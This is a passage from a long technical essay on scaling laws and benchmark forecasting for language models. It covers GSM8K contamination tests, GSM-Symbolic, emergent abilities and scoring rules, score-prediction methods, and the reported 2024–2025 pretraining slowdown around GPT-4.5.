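| Phi-1.5 | 32.4% | 27.4% |
| Claude 3 Opus | 80.2% | 82.4% |
| GPT-4o | 93.1% | 92.9% |

The largest drop was 8 points, and the leading models of the time showed almost none. Models that gave a higher probability to the text of the GSM8K test problems tended to drop more, which suggests that some had partly memorised them. But the correlation was modest, and some drops shrank when Zhang and colleagues changed the prompt. Developers may also have chosen training material, or the final version of a model, with GSM8K scores in mind. Mistral's largest model showed no drop, although its smaller ones did. The company is unlikely to have kept test problems out of only one model's training data, so Zhang and colleagues thought it more likely that a strong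 enough model learns to solve such problems even if it has seen the test.

Phi-1.5, the starting point for TinyGSM, lost 5 points on the new problems. If the finished system lost 8, it would score about 74 percent. On the 2021 trend line, 8 points correspond to a sevenfold difference in size, which would explain very little of an error by a factor of millions. However, testing a model on new problems of the same type cannot determine whether it has learned more than that type.

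### Changing the problems

Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues, mostly at Apple, tried to separate reasoning from familiarity with the problems in *GSM-Symbolic* (2024). They turned 100 GSM8K test problems into templates and generated 50 versions of each with new names and numbers. They also made harder versions with extra conditions, and a set called GSM-NoOp in which each problem contains an irrelevant statement. In one, Oliver picks kiwis on three days, and five of Sunday's are a bit smaller than average. The correct total is 190, but some models subtracted the five small kiwis and answered 185.

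| Model | Original 100 problems | New names and numbers | Two extra conditions | Irrelevant statement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-2 | 53.0% | 41.4% | 8.9% | 11.2% |
| Phi-3-mini | 85.0% | 80.7% | 37.5% | 18.0% |
| Gemma2-9b-it | 87.0% | 79.1% | 41.8% | 22.3% |
| GPT-4o | 95.0% | 94.9% | 88.0% | 63.1% |
| o1-preview | 96.0% | 92.7% | 94.0% | 77.4% |

Mirzadeh and colleagues suggested that language models imitate the steps of solutions from their training data rather than reason logically. In an experiment particularly relevant to TinyGSM, they trained Phi-3.5 on 10,000 problems with one extra condition. The model then did slightly better on other problems of that kind but worse on problems with two extra conditions.

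The extra conditions make problems harder for people too, so a lower score on them is not by itself a sign of imitation. But the gap between Phi-3-mini and o1-preview grew from 11 points on the original problems to more than 56 with two extra conditions. The score of o1-preview, which OpenAI had trained to reason, hardly changed. Two models can therefore both pass 80 percent on GSM8K and have very different abilities, which is a serious problem for any estimate that uses this score as its target.

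### Later tests

Later analysis weakened the evidence that new names and numbers lower scores. In ICLR Blogposts' *Towards more rigorous evaluations of language models* (2025), Desi Ivanova, Ilija Ilievski and Momchil Konstantinov pointed out that scores on sets of 100 problems vary by chance, with a margin of error of about 8 points for a score of 80 percent. They also noticed that the new problems could contain larger numbers. In one template, the total number of toys ranged from 100 to 500, compared with 62 in the original problem. They estimated that these larger numbers would lower Phi-3.5-mini's score on this template by 4.5 points through arithmetic errors alone. The model's overall drop on the benchmark was 5.9 points. In a later version of their paper, Mirzadeh and colleagues accepted that their results are not statistically significant under the critics' assumptions, but defended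 their own assumptions.

Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026), in *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, repeated the experiment on 20 of the original 25 models, using a statistical model that allowed some templates to be harder than others. Only 8 of the 20 models showed a significant drop, and in half of these the larger numbers could account for it. The other four drops seemed to have various causes. Phi-2 did as well on the new problems as on the old when it could write a program to do the arithmetic. For two models, Gemma-2-9b and Mathstral, Długosz and colleagues found no better explanation than patterns learned in training. The other 12 models may not be entirely robust, because with so few original problems a drop of several points could easily go undetected. All 20 models had fewer than 30 billion parameters, and none was recent.

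Adding irrelevant statements caused much larger drops, which chance cannot explain. *Revisiting GSM-Symbolic* (2026), a forum post, describes a March 2026 retest of GPT-4o and two newer models, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.6. Apple had not released the GSM-NoOp problems, so the retest used 945 new ones written by Opus 4.6. Across all 945, scores fell about as much as in the original study. But GPT-5.5 classified only 117 of the added statements as truly irrelevant. One of these was a bulk discount on orders larger than the one in the problem. One of the rejected statements said that the same bags had held a different weight last season, which a solver might reasonably take into account. On the 117 problems with truly irrelevant statements, scores fell by 0 to 2 points, too little to distinguish from chance.

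This suggests that many of the earlier errors came from treating an odd remark as a hint. The filtering leaves some doubt, because a language model may classify a statement as ambiguous for the same reason that other language models make errors on it. Opus 4.6, used as a second judge, kept 36 percent of the statements and often disagreed with GPT-5.5, but the drops also disappeared with the statements it kept. Giving the problems to people would show which statements are really misleading.

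The objection still applies to the small specialised models, because a score of 81.5 percent on GSM8K does not establish that a model with 1.3 billion parameters can reason about unfamiliar problems. But larger models pass the harder tests as well, so the objection does not justify the figure of 10^16. Developers rarely publish the sizes of those larger models, but the compute used to train them limits how large they could be. Training 10^16 parameters on just the 300 billion tokens used for GPT-3 would take 1.8 × 10^28 FLOP if every parameter were used for every token. That is about 36 times the estimate for Grok 4, the largest known training run.

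## Sudden gains and attempts to predict benchmark scores from smaller models

Many benchmark scores stay near zero, or near the level of random guessing, while training compute grows a hundredfold or more, and then rise steeply. The MATH and GSM8K estimates both assumed that scores climb steadily as models grow.

*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay et al., 2022) collects dozens of such cases. It defines an ability as emergent if small models lack it and large ones have it, so that extrapolating from the small models would not have predicted it. For example, on a test of three-digit addition and subtraction and two-digit multiplication, GPT-3 models scored close to zero over several orders of magnitude of training compute, then did much better at 13 billion parameters (about 2 × 10^22 FLOP). Google's LaMDA improved only at 68 billion parameters and 10^23 FLOP. On four-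 and five-digit numbers, GPT-3 improved only at its full 175 billion parameters.

Scores that stayed flat as models grew misled GPT-3's developers on another test, Word in Context, which asks whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. Their largest model did no better than chance. They suggested that the network's design or training objective might be at fault, and proposed training a model of similar size that reads text in both directions. Chinchilla also did no better than chance, but PaLM, with 540 billion parameters and 2.5 × 10^24 FLOP of training compute, scored well above chance without such a redesign.

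The scale at which an ability appears also depends on the method. Training LaMDA models to write out intermediate results began to help with eight-digit addition at 40 million parameters, less than a four-thousandth of the size GPT-3 needed for shorter sums with only a few examples in its prompt. A method can also help only above a certain scale, as when chain-of-thought prompting beat ordinary prompting in LaMDA only from about 10^23 FLOP. That is consistent with the disappointing result Hendrycks and colleagues got from written steps with the far smaller GPT-2.

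### Ten steps in a row

A steadily improving model can produce a sudden jump in scores, as in janus's example of a task that one bad token ruins. If a problem takes k independent steps, all of which have to be right, and the model gets each one right with probability p, the probabilities multiply and the whole answer is right with probability

p^k

The table applies this to a ten-step problem and an invented family of models in which each tenfold increase in size halves the error rate per step.

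| Tenfold increases in size | Success per step | Success on all ten steps |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.20 | 0.0% |
| 1 | 0.60 | 0.6% |
| 2 | 0.80 | 10.7% |
| 3 | 0.90 | 34.9% |
| 4 | 0.95 | 59.9% |
| 6.3 | 0.99 | 90.4% |

A forecaster who has only the two smallest models sees a gain of 0.6 points per tenfold increase. Extending that trend in a straight line predicts a score of 60 percent after about 98 more tenfold increases, but the real score reaches that level after three. The MATH scores of 2021 were in this flat region.

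A line through the scores at 0.80 and 0.90 is much more accurate at first. It predicts 59.0 percent for the next model, and the true score is 59.9. But the line reaches 100 percent at a size where the true score is about 86, so this method overestimates scores near the top of the curve after greatly underestimating them at the bottom.

When the error rate per step, e, is small, p^k is close to exp(−k × e). If e follows a power law in model size, then

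score ≈ exp(−k × A/N^a)

The logarithm of the score therefore also follows a power law, with no break. Doubling the number of steps has the same effect as doubling the error rate, which in this example takes a tenfold increase in model size to offset. A ten-step problem therefore requires a model about 3.3 orders of magnitude larger than a one-step problem does to reach the same score.

Small tests make the flat part look even flatter. A model with a true score of 0.6 percent will score zero on a 100-problem test more than half the time, and the forecaster then has no slope to extrapolate.

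In practice, steps are not independent, and a model may correct some of its mistakes. If checking its work let the model fix half of its wrong steps, its success rate per step would rise from 0.90 to 0.95, and its score on ten-step problems would rise from 35 to 60 percent with no change in model size.

### Whether the scoring rule creates the jump

Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo used essentially this calculation in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023) to argue that many sudden gains come from the way researchers score answers. They found that over 92 percent of the emergent abilities others had listed for BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 tasks, appeared under just two scoring rules. Exact string match gives no credit to an answer with any error. Multiple-choice grade gives full credit if the model assigns its highest probability to the right option, and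 none otherwise. Under the second rule, a model that raises the probability of the right option from 10 to 30 percent still gets no credit if it gives a wrong option 35 percent.

Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo then collected GPT-3's answers to four-digit additions and two-digit multiplications and scored them in two ways. Under exact matching, accuracy showed the familiar jump across the four available models, which ranged from 350 million to 175 billion parameters. When they counted the wrong tokens in each answer instead, performance improved smoothly with model size. With a larger set of test problems, even the smallest model scored above chance under exact matching, and accuracy fell roughly geometrically as answers got longer, as p^k implies. They also produced apparent jumps in image-processing networks, where they knew of no earlier reports of jumps, by choosing a strict enough scoring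 rule.

Wei and colleagues had considered this explanation a year earlier. On six BIG-Bench tasks, they found that the loss on the correct answers was already improving in small models whose scores were still near chance. But they considered the explanation incomplete because it does not account for why the individual steps of a solution become good when they do. They also could not use the loss to predict the scale at which scores would jump.

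The smoother measure also gives partial credit for answers that many users would count as wrong. The sum of 4,127 and 3,865 is 7,992, and a model that answers 2,992 has only one digit wrong but is off by 5,000. For someone who needs correct totals, the jump in correct totals is real. Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo show that such a jump can result from gradual improvement, which researchers may be able to measure in advance.

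Some sudden gains remain when performance is scored with continuous measures. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) tracked models' scores on MMLU and C-Eval, a Chinese exam benchmark, over the course of training. It compared accuracy with two continuous measures, the probability of the right answer and the Brier score, which is based on the squared error of the predicted probabilities. All three measures stayed flat until the pretraining loss fell below a certain value, and then improved.

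*Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025) found another kind of jump by training the same small addition model many times from different random starting points. The results fell into separate clusters, even when the researchers replaced exact matching with a continuous measure, the loss on the worst token of each answer. If models of the same size can end in either of two states, an experimenter who trains only one model at each size may mistake a lucky run for a threshold in model size. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on how AI models work internally, concludes that the choice of measure explains some reported jumps but not all of them. Researchers have also seen sharp changes within single training runs, both in the losses on individual examples and in the models' internal representations.

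### Hard questions that get worse before they get better

A flat average can also hide large changes in opposite directions. Wu and Lo (2024), in *U-Shaped and Inverted-U Scaling Behind Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, tested 56 models on the 14,042 questions of MMLU and sorted the questions into ten levels of difficulty. They scored each model by the probability it gave to the right option. As training compute grew, performance on the hardest questions first fell and later recovered, while performance on the easiest rose, dipped, and then kept rising. At first the two trends roughly cancelled, so the overall score hardly moved. It began to climb at about the point where performance on the easy questions started to improve again.

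One of the hard questions asks which way heat doesn't flow, according to the second law of thermodynamics. The answer is "cold to hot without external energy". Models trained with less than about 3 × 10^22 FLOP gave this option an average probability of 18 percent, the lowest of the four. They gave 29 percent to "hot to cold without external energy", which would be right without the word "doesn't" in the question. As models improve, they may at first do worse on such a question because they have learned which way heat flows but don't yet account for the negation.

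Wu and Lo's continuous measure removed the jump in scores on a Persian question-answering task but not on MMLU or arithmetic, which is further evidence that the scoring rule does not explain every sudden gain.

Wu and Lo also used the pattern to make forecasts. Using only models below the jump, they fitted separate curves to the easy and hard questions, extended both, and averaged them. On three tasks, this predicted the rise better than an S-curve fitted to the overall score. But the test was easier than a real forecast, because they located each jump by eye before deciding which models to leave out, and chose the shapes of their curves after seeing how the two groups of questions behaved.

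According to *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* (2024), multiple-choice scores are also hard to predict because they depend on how much probability a model gives to the particular wrong options as well as to the right one. Predicting only the probability of the right answer isn't enough to tell whether it will be higher than that of every wrong option.

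### What OpenAI predicted about GPT-4

The best-known forecasts of a large model's performance appear in OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023). OpenAI forecast GPT-4's loss on the company's own code, and Xiao contrasted this forecast with his own failed extrapolations. OpenAI also tried to predict GPT-4's score on the programming test HumanEval from models trained with at most a thousandth of the compute.

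For this forecast, OpenAI extrapolated the logarithm of the pass rate, which is the share of a model's attempts at a problem that succeed. Averaged over a group of problems, it followed

−(average log of the pass rate) = A/C^a

where C is training compute. This is the same shape as the formula for a chain of steps. Taking the logarithm turns p^k into k × log p, so a long problem no longer looks flat and then steep.

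OpenAI excluded the 15 hardest problems, sorted the others into six groups by how well smaller models did on them, and registered its predictions before training finished. It published the curve for the third-easiest group, where the prediction was very accurate. Predictions for the other groups were almost as accurate, except for the easiest group, where GPT-4 did worse than predicted.

The method requires every model in the fit to solve every problem at least once in many attempts. It therefore excludes problems the small models never solve, where a sudden gain would be most surprising. The average logarithm of the pass rate also differs from a benchmark score. If a model solves one problem every time and another 1 percent of the time, its average pass rate is about 50 percent, but the average of the logarithms corresponds to a pass rate of 10 percent. OpenAI's prediction succeeded over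 three orders of magnitude, but on problems chosen because small models' performance on them could be measured.

The same report gives an example of a capability that remained hard to predict. The Inverse Scaling Prize, a contest, had collected tasks on which larger models did worse than smaller ones. In one of them, "hindsight neglect", a model reads about a bet and has to judge whether taking it was a good decision. Someone who stakes $100 on a 5 percent chance of winning $200 has decided badly, even if the bet wins. OpenAI's earlier models got worse at this task as they grew, and a trend line through their scores would have put GPT-4 lower still, but GPT-4 reversed the trend. *Inverse scaling can become U-shaped* (2022) had reported such reversals a few months before, so one was known to be possible, but the smaller models' falling scores did not indicate at what scale it would happen.

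### Curves with a bend

An ordinary power law cannot describe a score that turns a corner. Caballero, Gupta and colleagues (2022), in *Broken Neural Scaling Laws*, proposed a formula that can. With one bend, it reads

y = a + b × x^(−c) × (1 + (x/d)^(1/f))^(−g × f)

Here y is a measure of performance, such as the error rate, and x is the quantity being scaled, such as compute or the number of training examples. The bend lies at x = d. Well below it, the last factor is almost 1, and the curve is a power law with exponent c and a floor of a. Well above it, the last factor behaves like (x/d)^(−g), so the exponent becomes c + g. The constant f sets how sharp the bend is, and smaller values make it sharper. Each further bend adds another factor of the same form, and a negative g can make performance worsen for a while as x grows.

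Caballero and colleagues compared this formula with four simpler ones on results they had held out of the fit. This is a stronger test than a good fit alone, since a curve with enough bends can match any smooth set of points. The formula gave the most accurate extrapolation on 69 percent of the image-classification tasks and 75 percent of the language tasks, while the next best formula was most accurate on 14 and 10 percent. But in nearly all these tests, the data used for the fit already included the region around the bend, so the formula was extending a curve that had already bent.

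In an experiment on four-digit addition, they trained a small network on varying numbers of examples, averaging more than 1,000 runs at each number. The network's error began to fall much faster at around 415 examples. The formula predicted the rest of the curve accurately only if the fit included runs with at least 720 examples.

Earlier points help so little because a sharp bend barely affects them. With f = 0.1 and g = 1, the last factor is 0.9999 at half the scale of the bend, so the bend has lowered the curve there by a hundredth of a percent. At twice the scale of the bend, the factor is 0.5. A forecaster would have to measure the early errors almost perfectly to detect a change that will soon halve them. With ordinary noise, a flat run of scores fits a bend just beyond the largest model as well as it fits no bend.

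### How far forecasts have reached since 2025

Lourie and colleagues found that only 39 percent of tasks improved predictably. *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training* (Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues, 2025), a direct reply from Apple, argued that benchmark scores are predictable enough when forecast straight from compute. Other groups have tried to forecast scores from repeated attempts, the early part of a training run, or easier versions of the test.

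| Study | What the forecast uses | Longest extrapolation | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lourie and colleagues | loss, on 46 tasks | none, a test of fit | 18 tasks improve smoothly and predictably |
| Krajewski and colleagues | compute, on 12 benchmarks | 6.7 times the compute | average error of 2.0 points |
| Schaeffer and colleagues, Pythia models | compute and number of attempts, on GSM8K | reliable to about 100 times the compute | about 10% error in the log of the pass rate |
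| *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* | first fifth of a training run, on 66 tasks | 5 times the training | average error of 2.0 points, against 3.6 for an S-curve |
| *Hinted Scaling Laws* | scores with hints, on GSM8K | 1,000 times the compute | error below 3 points, against 13 for an ordinary curve |

The first two results conflict less than they seem to. Lourie and colleagues asked how often the relation between loss and score is close to a straight line after a simple transformation, a test that a task with an orderly S-curve could fail. They also included models trained on different text, and showed that the choice of text for measuring loss can reverse a conclusion. On CoQA, a set of conversational questions, models trained on the RedPajama dataset seemed to improve sooner than models trained on the C4 dataset when loss was measured on ordinary web text, but C4 seemed better when it was measured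 on computer code. *Small-Scale Experiments*, which has the same lead author, still held in 2026 that better measures reduce the irregularity of benchmark scores but do not remove it.

Krajewski and colleagues controlled nearly everything that varied in the other study. They trained 130 models of up to 17 billion parameters themselves, and for their main test kept the number of tokens per parameter at 20. The formula they fitted was

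−log(score) = A/C^a

after rescaling multiple-choice scores so that random guessing counts as zero. They chose it because it matched the data, but it is the curve that a chain of steps would produce. They fitted it to runs of up to 6 × 10^21 FLOP and predicted larger ones. Errors ranged from half a point on SciQ, a set of science questions, to 5.6 points on GSM8K. A broken power law with one bend had an average error of 2.5 points, so its extra constants brought no overall advantage here, although it won on half of the benchmarks.

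This reply is limited evidence because its longest extrapolation was less than one order of magnitude. The researchers also dropped runs that scored within 5 points of chance, because those scores were too noisy. The test therefore covered models only after they had left the flat part of the curve. The formula also assumes that enough compute would bring a perfect score, but errors in a benchmark's answer key can make that impossible.

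As with loss, even an accurate score forecast can give a poor estimate of the compute needed to reach a target score. On a curve of this shape where each tenfold increase in compute halves −log(score), going from 60 to 62 percent takes about 1.25 times the compute, while going from 95 to 97 percent takes 5.6 times. A 2-point forecast error therefore changes the compute estimate much more near the top of the curve than in the middle.

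Most of the tasks that people care about require a model to write an answer, but none of the 46 tasks in the study by Lourie and colleagues did. Schaeffer and colleagues studied such tasks with the Pythia models, using pass-at-k, the probability that at least one of k attempts succeeds (earlier, k counted steps). More attempts made the fitted curves steeper. With few attempts, the curve based on compute levelled off at a pass rate of about 14 percent on GSM8K, while a curve based on parameters and tokens, fitted to the same models, levelled off at about 2 percent. By a few hundred attempts, neither curve had a ceiling, which shows that the ceiling depends on the formula and the number of attempts as much as on the models.

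They also tried forecasting from the probability that a model assigns to a worked reference solution. The constants of this third curve were stable even when it was fitted only to models about five orders of magnitude below the target in compute, while the other two curves needed models within about two orders of magnitude. This stability did not make its predictions more accurate overall. Using the curve before a training run would also require first forecasting the probability that the new model will assign to the reference solutions.

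*Neural Neural Scaling Laws* trains a small network to predict how scores develop, instead of choosing a formula. The network learned from the histories of 144 training runs, with models of 90 million to 1 billion parameters. Shown the first 20 percent of a new run, it predicted the scores over the rest more accurately than an S-curve did, even though the S-curve was given the true future loss. On unfamiliar model families, the errors of the S-curve and of a broken power law were around four times as large as on new runs of familiar models. The network picked the better of two training set-ups 77 percent of the time. That could save a developer a good deal of money, but a forecaster can use the method only after training of the model in question has started.

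### Hints as a substitute for scale

*Hinted Scaling Laws* (November 2026) extrapolates the furthest of these methods, and it works on the flat part of the curve, where scores are near zero. The researchers gradually make a test easier until small models can pass some of it. They show a model the first part of a worked solution, or the whole solution with some words hidden, or they let a stronger model influence its choice of tokens. With half the words of the solution visible, every Delphi model from 9 × 10^18 FLOP upwards scored above 7 percent on GSM8K. Without hints, the models stayed near zero until 10^22 FLOP.

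The chain-of-steps formula helps explain why this works. A model with a success rate of 0.60 per step solves a ten-step problem 0.6 percent of the time. If a hint supplies five of the steps, it succeeds 7.8 percent of the time, which a test of ordinary size can measure. The researchers found that more hints and more scale raise scores in similar ways, so they fitted a single S-curve to both and used it to predict the score of a large model with no hints.

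With Delphi models of up to 10^20 FLOP and a stronger model's influence as the hint, this method predicted the 10^23 FLOP model's GSM8K score of 25.9 percent to within 3 points. An ordinary curve fitted to the same small models predicted a score 13 points too low, and including models of up to 10^22 FLOP reduced the error only to 12 points. The researchers also tested published model families on AIME and on Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very difficult academic questions. Across all the tests, the median error fell from 21 points to 4.3. Earlier methods had not been tested on benchmarks this hard. *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* (May 2026) noted that nobody had tried the existing laws on graduate-level science or olympiad programming.

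For their main comparison, the researchers chose cases in which some models in a family scored zero and others did not, so it cannot show how often the method would predict a gain that never happens. Hints also require a solution, or a model that can already do better on the test, so none can be given for a problem that no person or machine has solved.

### Scores attainable at a given amount of compute

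All these forecasts assume that the larger model will be trained much like the smaller ones. In *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026) examined what happens when developers change their methods. They gathered scores for about 7,000 model versions from 2022 to 2026, most of which had been trained further after pretraining. For each amount of pretraining compute, they estimated the score that only 2 percent of models exceed. An S-curve described this upper boundary well. They then fitted the curve to models from one period and checked it against those of the next, usually three months later.

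The boundary remained accurate on four of six benchmarks, where newer models exceeded it about as often as expected, to within 2 percentage points. These were GPQA (graduate-level science questions), MMLU-Pro (a harder version of MMLU), BBH (difficult tasks from BIG-Bench) and MuSR (reasoning about long stories). Results on the instruction-following benchmark drifted somewhat at first. The clearest exception was the hardest level of MATH, where newer models kept beating the old boundary.

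The exception seems to be specific to mathematics, since BBH and MuSR also test reasoning. Developers have devoted a great deal of special training to mathematics. Models that had only been pretrained were already close to the boundary on MMLU-Pro but far below it on MATH, so later training made a much larger difference on MATH.

Between the earliest and latest models in the data, the score that a model with 13 billion parameters could reach rose from 3 to 94 percent on the hardest MATH problems and from 15 to 52 percent on MMLU-Pro. The rise on MMLU-Pro is consistent with the stable boundary for that benchmark, because the boundary depends on compute rather than model size, and developers now train small models on far more text. Training a 13-billion-parameter model on 13 trillion tokens, for example, takes about 10^24 FLOP.

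Leaked test problems could explain some of the gains in mathematics. Zhang and colleagues checked whether models released after the 2025 AIME contest did better on it than expected from their MATH500 scores. Among 90 models, they found a small difference in that direction, but it could easily have been due to chance.

Their measure of compute includes only the base model's pretraining. A small model later trained on a larger model's solutions is therefore counted as using little compute, even if training the larger model took a lot.

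## The reported slowdown of 2024 and 2025

In November 2024, several publications reported that the next large models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had fallen short of expectations, and headlines said that scaling laws were breaking down. The reports relied on anonymous employees, who described how capable the models seemed rather than how the models' loss compared with a forecast.

*Next-Gen Models Show Limited Gains*, a summary from the education company DeepLearning.AI, collects the main claims. OpenAI's next model, code-named Orion, matched GPT-4 after a quarter of its training, but once finished it improved on GPT-4 by far less than GPT-4 had on GPT-3. Google staff said the next Gemini was improving more slowly than expected, despite more data and computing power. Anthropic delayed Claude 3.5 Opus, the largest model in its family, which reportedly did not perform well enough for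 its size and cost.

The heads of the companies disagreed. Sam Altman of OpenAI wrote, "There is no wall." Dario Amodei of Anthropic saw no sign of levelling off but said it could come at any time. Ilya Sutskever, who co-founded OpenAI and later left, thought the age of scaling was over and that "scaling the right thing matters now more than ever".

The claim about Orion is weaker evidence against the scaling laws than it seems. According to *Notes and updates on GPT-5*, a 2025 forum post, GPT-4 took roughly 100 times the compute of GPT-3, but Orion took only about ten times the compute of GPT-4. Under the Chinchilla formula, each tenfold increase in compute removes about 30 percent of the reducible loss. If GPT-3's reducible loss is set at 100, GPT-4's would be 49 and Orion's 34, a drop of 51 followed by a drop of 15. Nor did matching GPT-4 early in the run mean that Orion would end up far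 better, since loss falls fastest at the start. In the formula, the part of the loss due to limited training text shrinks by only about a third over the last three quarters of a run.

### GPT-4.5

OpenAI released Orion in February 2025 as GPT-4.5 but did not publish its size or training compute. In a 2025 analysis of why GPT-5 needed less training compute than GPT-4.5, Epoch AI guesses that training GPT-4.5 cost slightly less than the roughly $500 million spent on Grok 4. Developers paid $75 per million input tokens for GPT-4.5, 30 times the price of GPT-4o, OpenAI's standard model at the time.

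OpenAI's own launch figures compared it with GPT-4o and with o3-mini, a small, cheap model that had gone through reasoning training.

| Test | GPT-4o | GPT-4.5 | o3-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMMLU (exam questions in many languages) | 81.5% | 85.1% | 81.1% |
| GPQA (graduate-level science) | 53.6% | 71.4% | 79.7% |
| SWE-bench Verified (repairing real software) | 30.7% | 38.0% | 61.0% |
| AIME 2024 (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 36.7% | 87.3% |

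GPT-4.5 beat GPT-4o on every row, and on AIME it solved four times as many problems. It also outperformed o3-mini on knowledge, but a much cheaper model gave better results in mathematics and code. Josh You, a data analyst at Epoch AI, believes that OpenAI itself judged GPT-4.5 worse at coding than Claude 3.6 Sonnet, a smaller model from Anthropic. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* quotes him as saying that this was "a big disaster" from OpenAI's perspective.

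Timing made the gain look smaller than it was. *Pre-training isn't dead, it’s just resting*, a blog post, points out that users had met GPT-4 straight after GPT-3.5, whereas between GPT-4 and GPT-4.5 OpenAI released GPT-4 Turbo, many versions of GPT-4o and its first reasoning models. After two years of these improvements, GPT-4.5 was much less surprising. A fair measure of the extra pretraining's effect would compare GPT-4.5 with the original GPT-4 of March 2023, or compare the two after the same later training, but few users had any reason to do that.

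### Whether the loss left its curve

No laboratory is known to have published a loss curve in which a large model's loss was clearly higher than forecast. This is only weak evidence that losses matched the forecasts, because laboratories publish few losses and have commercial reasons not to disclose a failed forecast.

The evidence made public so far points against a slowdown. Weights & Biases' *OpenAI opens up about Pre-training GPT-4.5* summarises a 2025 discussion in which members of the OpenAI team described how they trained the model. They said that a lower pretraining loss had improved it in every area. They also found that teaching a model to reason better in one domain did not reliably help it in others.

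More direct evidence appeared in November 2026, when OpenAI released measurements of how well its base models (models that have only been pretrained) predict computer code that was not in their training data. The measurements cover models from GPT-3.5 to GPT-6.2 Astra, including GPT-4 and GPT-4.5, as well as an unreleased internal model. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, welcomed the release as the first such information from a closed laboratory and took it as confirmation that pretraining was still improving models.

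The series of losses is good evidence against a plateau, at least for code. It can't show whether the losses followed a scaling law, because it plots them against dates rather than compute, and OpenAI changed its training text and methods over the same period. A laboratory could keep losses falling with better data even if adding compute alone no longer lowered them.

The loss may also have fallen as scaling laws predicted while the skills that users pay for improved only slowly. A plausible reason is that most web text has nothing to do with mathematics or programming, so a model that already predicts it well may use much of its extra capacity to learn forum slang, minor celebrities and the habits of individual writers. GPT-4.5's strong results on general knowledge fit this explanation. Its 27-point gain on AIME fits less well, although some of that gain may have come from training after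 pretraining.

### Running short of good text

The employees quoted in 2024 said that developers had already collected most of the high-quality text on the web, and that text written by other models was a poor substitute. According to *Next-Gen Models Show Limited Gains*, OpenAI found that pretraining Orion on such synthetic data made it too much like its predecessors. The GPT-4.5 team later said that data had replaced compute as the main constraint. *GPT-4.5*, a set of notes on the same discussion, concludes that researchers will start to judge methods by how much they reduce the loss for a given amount of data, rather than for a given amount of compute.

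A shortage of text can make a scaling law look broken even when it holds exactly. Suppose a developer has 15 trillion good tokens and cannot get more. A model with a trillion parameters trained on all of them has a reducible loss of 0.118 under the Chinchilla formula.

| Parameters | Compute, relative to the first run | Reducible loss | Fall from the row above |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^12 | 1 | 0.118 | |
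| 10^13 | 10 | 0.099 | 16% |
| 10^14 | 100 | 0.091 | 8% |

With enough text for balanced growth, each of those steps would have removed about 30 percent. An engineer who had fitted a curve of loss against compute while text was plentiful would see the new runs drift above the curve and might well report that scaling had stopped working. The three-term formula would have predicted every value because it counts text separately.

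It is unclear how much of Orion's trouble this explains, because the public accounts do not give the amount of text OpenAI had or how much of it was repeated. Repetition also causes losses of its own, as the ByteDance experiments showed. A shortage is at least consistent with all three companies running into trouble at about the same time, since they all draw on the same web.

### Better returns elsewhere

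By late 2025, the laboratories had an economic reason to stop enlarging their pretraining runs. In an Epoch AI example that uses round numbers, spending $200 million on pretraining and $2 million on later training might produce a model like GPT-4.5. With the new techniques for reasoning training, the same $2 million of later training could bring a model with only $20 million of pretraining to a similar overall level. The tenfold saving on pretraining is a rough estimate from limited data, and it varies by benchmark.

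This explains why GPT-5, released in August 2025, probably used less training compute than GPT-4.5, even though each earlier whole-numbered GPT had used about 100 times as much as the one before. Epoch AI still found dramatic gains from GPT-4 to GPT-5 on the benchmarks that mattered at the time, as there had been from GPT-3 to GPT-4. OpenAI could have applied the new training to GPT-4.5, but experiments on a large model are slow and expensive, and competitors were already ahead in coding. The company's spending on compute for research and development was still on course to rise from about $5 billion in 2024 to about $9 billion in 2025.

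Chips were scarce as well. You estimated that OpenAI had around 500,000 of them at the start of 2025, and that a pretraining run of 10^27 FLOP, the next step in the old pattern, would have needed at least 200,000 and probably more. According to Transformer, the run would have occupied about half of the company's chips for three months, when it also needed them to serve customers and run experiments. Making models 100 times larger every two years requires ten times as much computing capacity every year, which You considers unrealistic. Making them 100 times larger every three years might be feasible, with capacity growing fivefold a year.

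The companies that kept spending heavily did not pull ahead, which does favour the sceptics. xAI's Grok 4, despite the large amount of compute used to train it, was not markedly better than GPT-5 or Claude Opus 4, and Llama 4 Behemoth, a very large model from Meta, did not clearly beat the best of its rivals. Andrew Lohn, of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, thinks that xAI "tried to brute force their way to a result" with weaker algorithms. That is a guess, but a reasonable one given how much training recipes differ. The gaps that Magic calculated between its own recipe and those of other developers would outweigh the difference in scale between Grok 4 and its competitors.

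This explanation for the slowdown has the best support, because it rests on spending decisions that outsiders can partly check. It also limits what anyone can conclude from the slowdown. According to Epoch AI, most leading models released in the two and a half years after GPT-4 used less than three times its training compute. Tripling the compute removes only about 16 percent of the reducible loss, so for most of that period the laboratories barely tested whether much larger runs would be worthwhile.

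### What the critics argued

Well before the press reports, the psychologist and AI researcher Gary Marcus warned in a March 2022 article, "Deep learning is hitting a wall", that scaling laws are observations that might stop holding, as Moore's law of computer chips arguably had. He also argued that they describe how well a model predicts words, which is not the same as comprehension. Prominent people in the field ridiculed him. Nearly three years later, Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, made almost the same comparison with Moore's law, and Marcus (2025) quoted him in *The most underreported and important story in AI right now*.

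Both of Marcus's 2022 arguments were sound. The first was that loss is only weakly linked to ability, which has been a problem for every forecast of reasoning. The second was that the scaling laws "might not hold forever", and Kaplan and colleagues had themselves expected their power laws to fail eventually. But this doesn't establish when the laws would fail, so it doesn't support the claim in Marcus's title that the wall was near.

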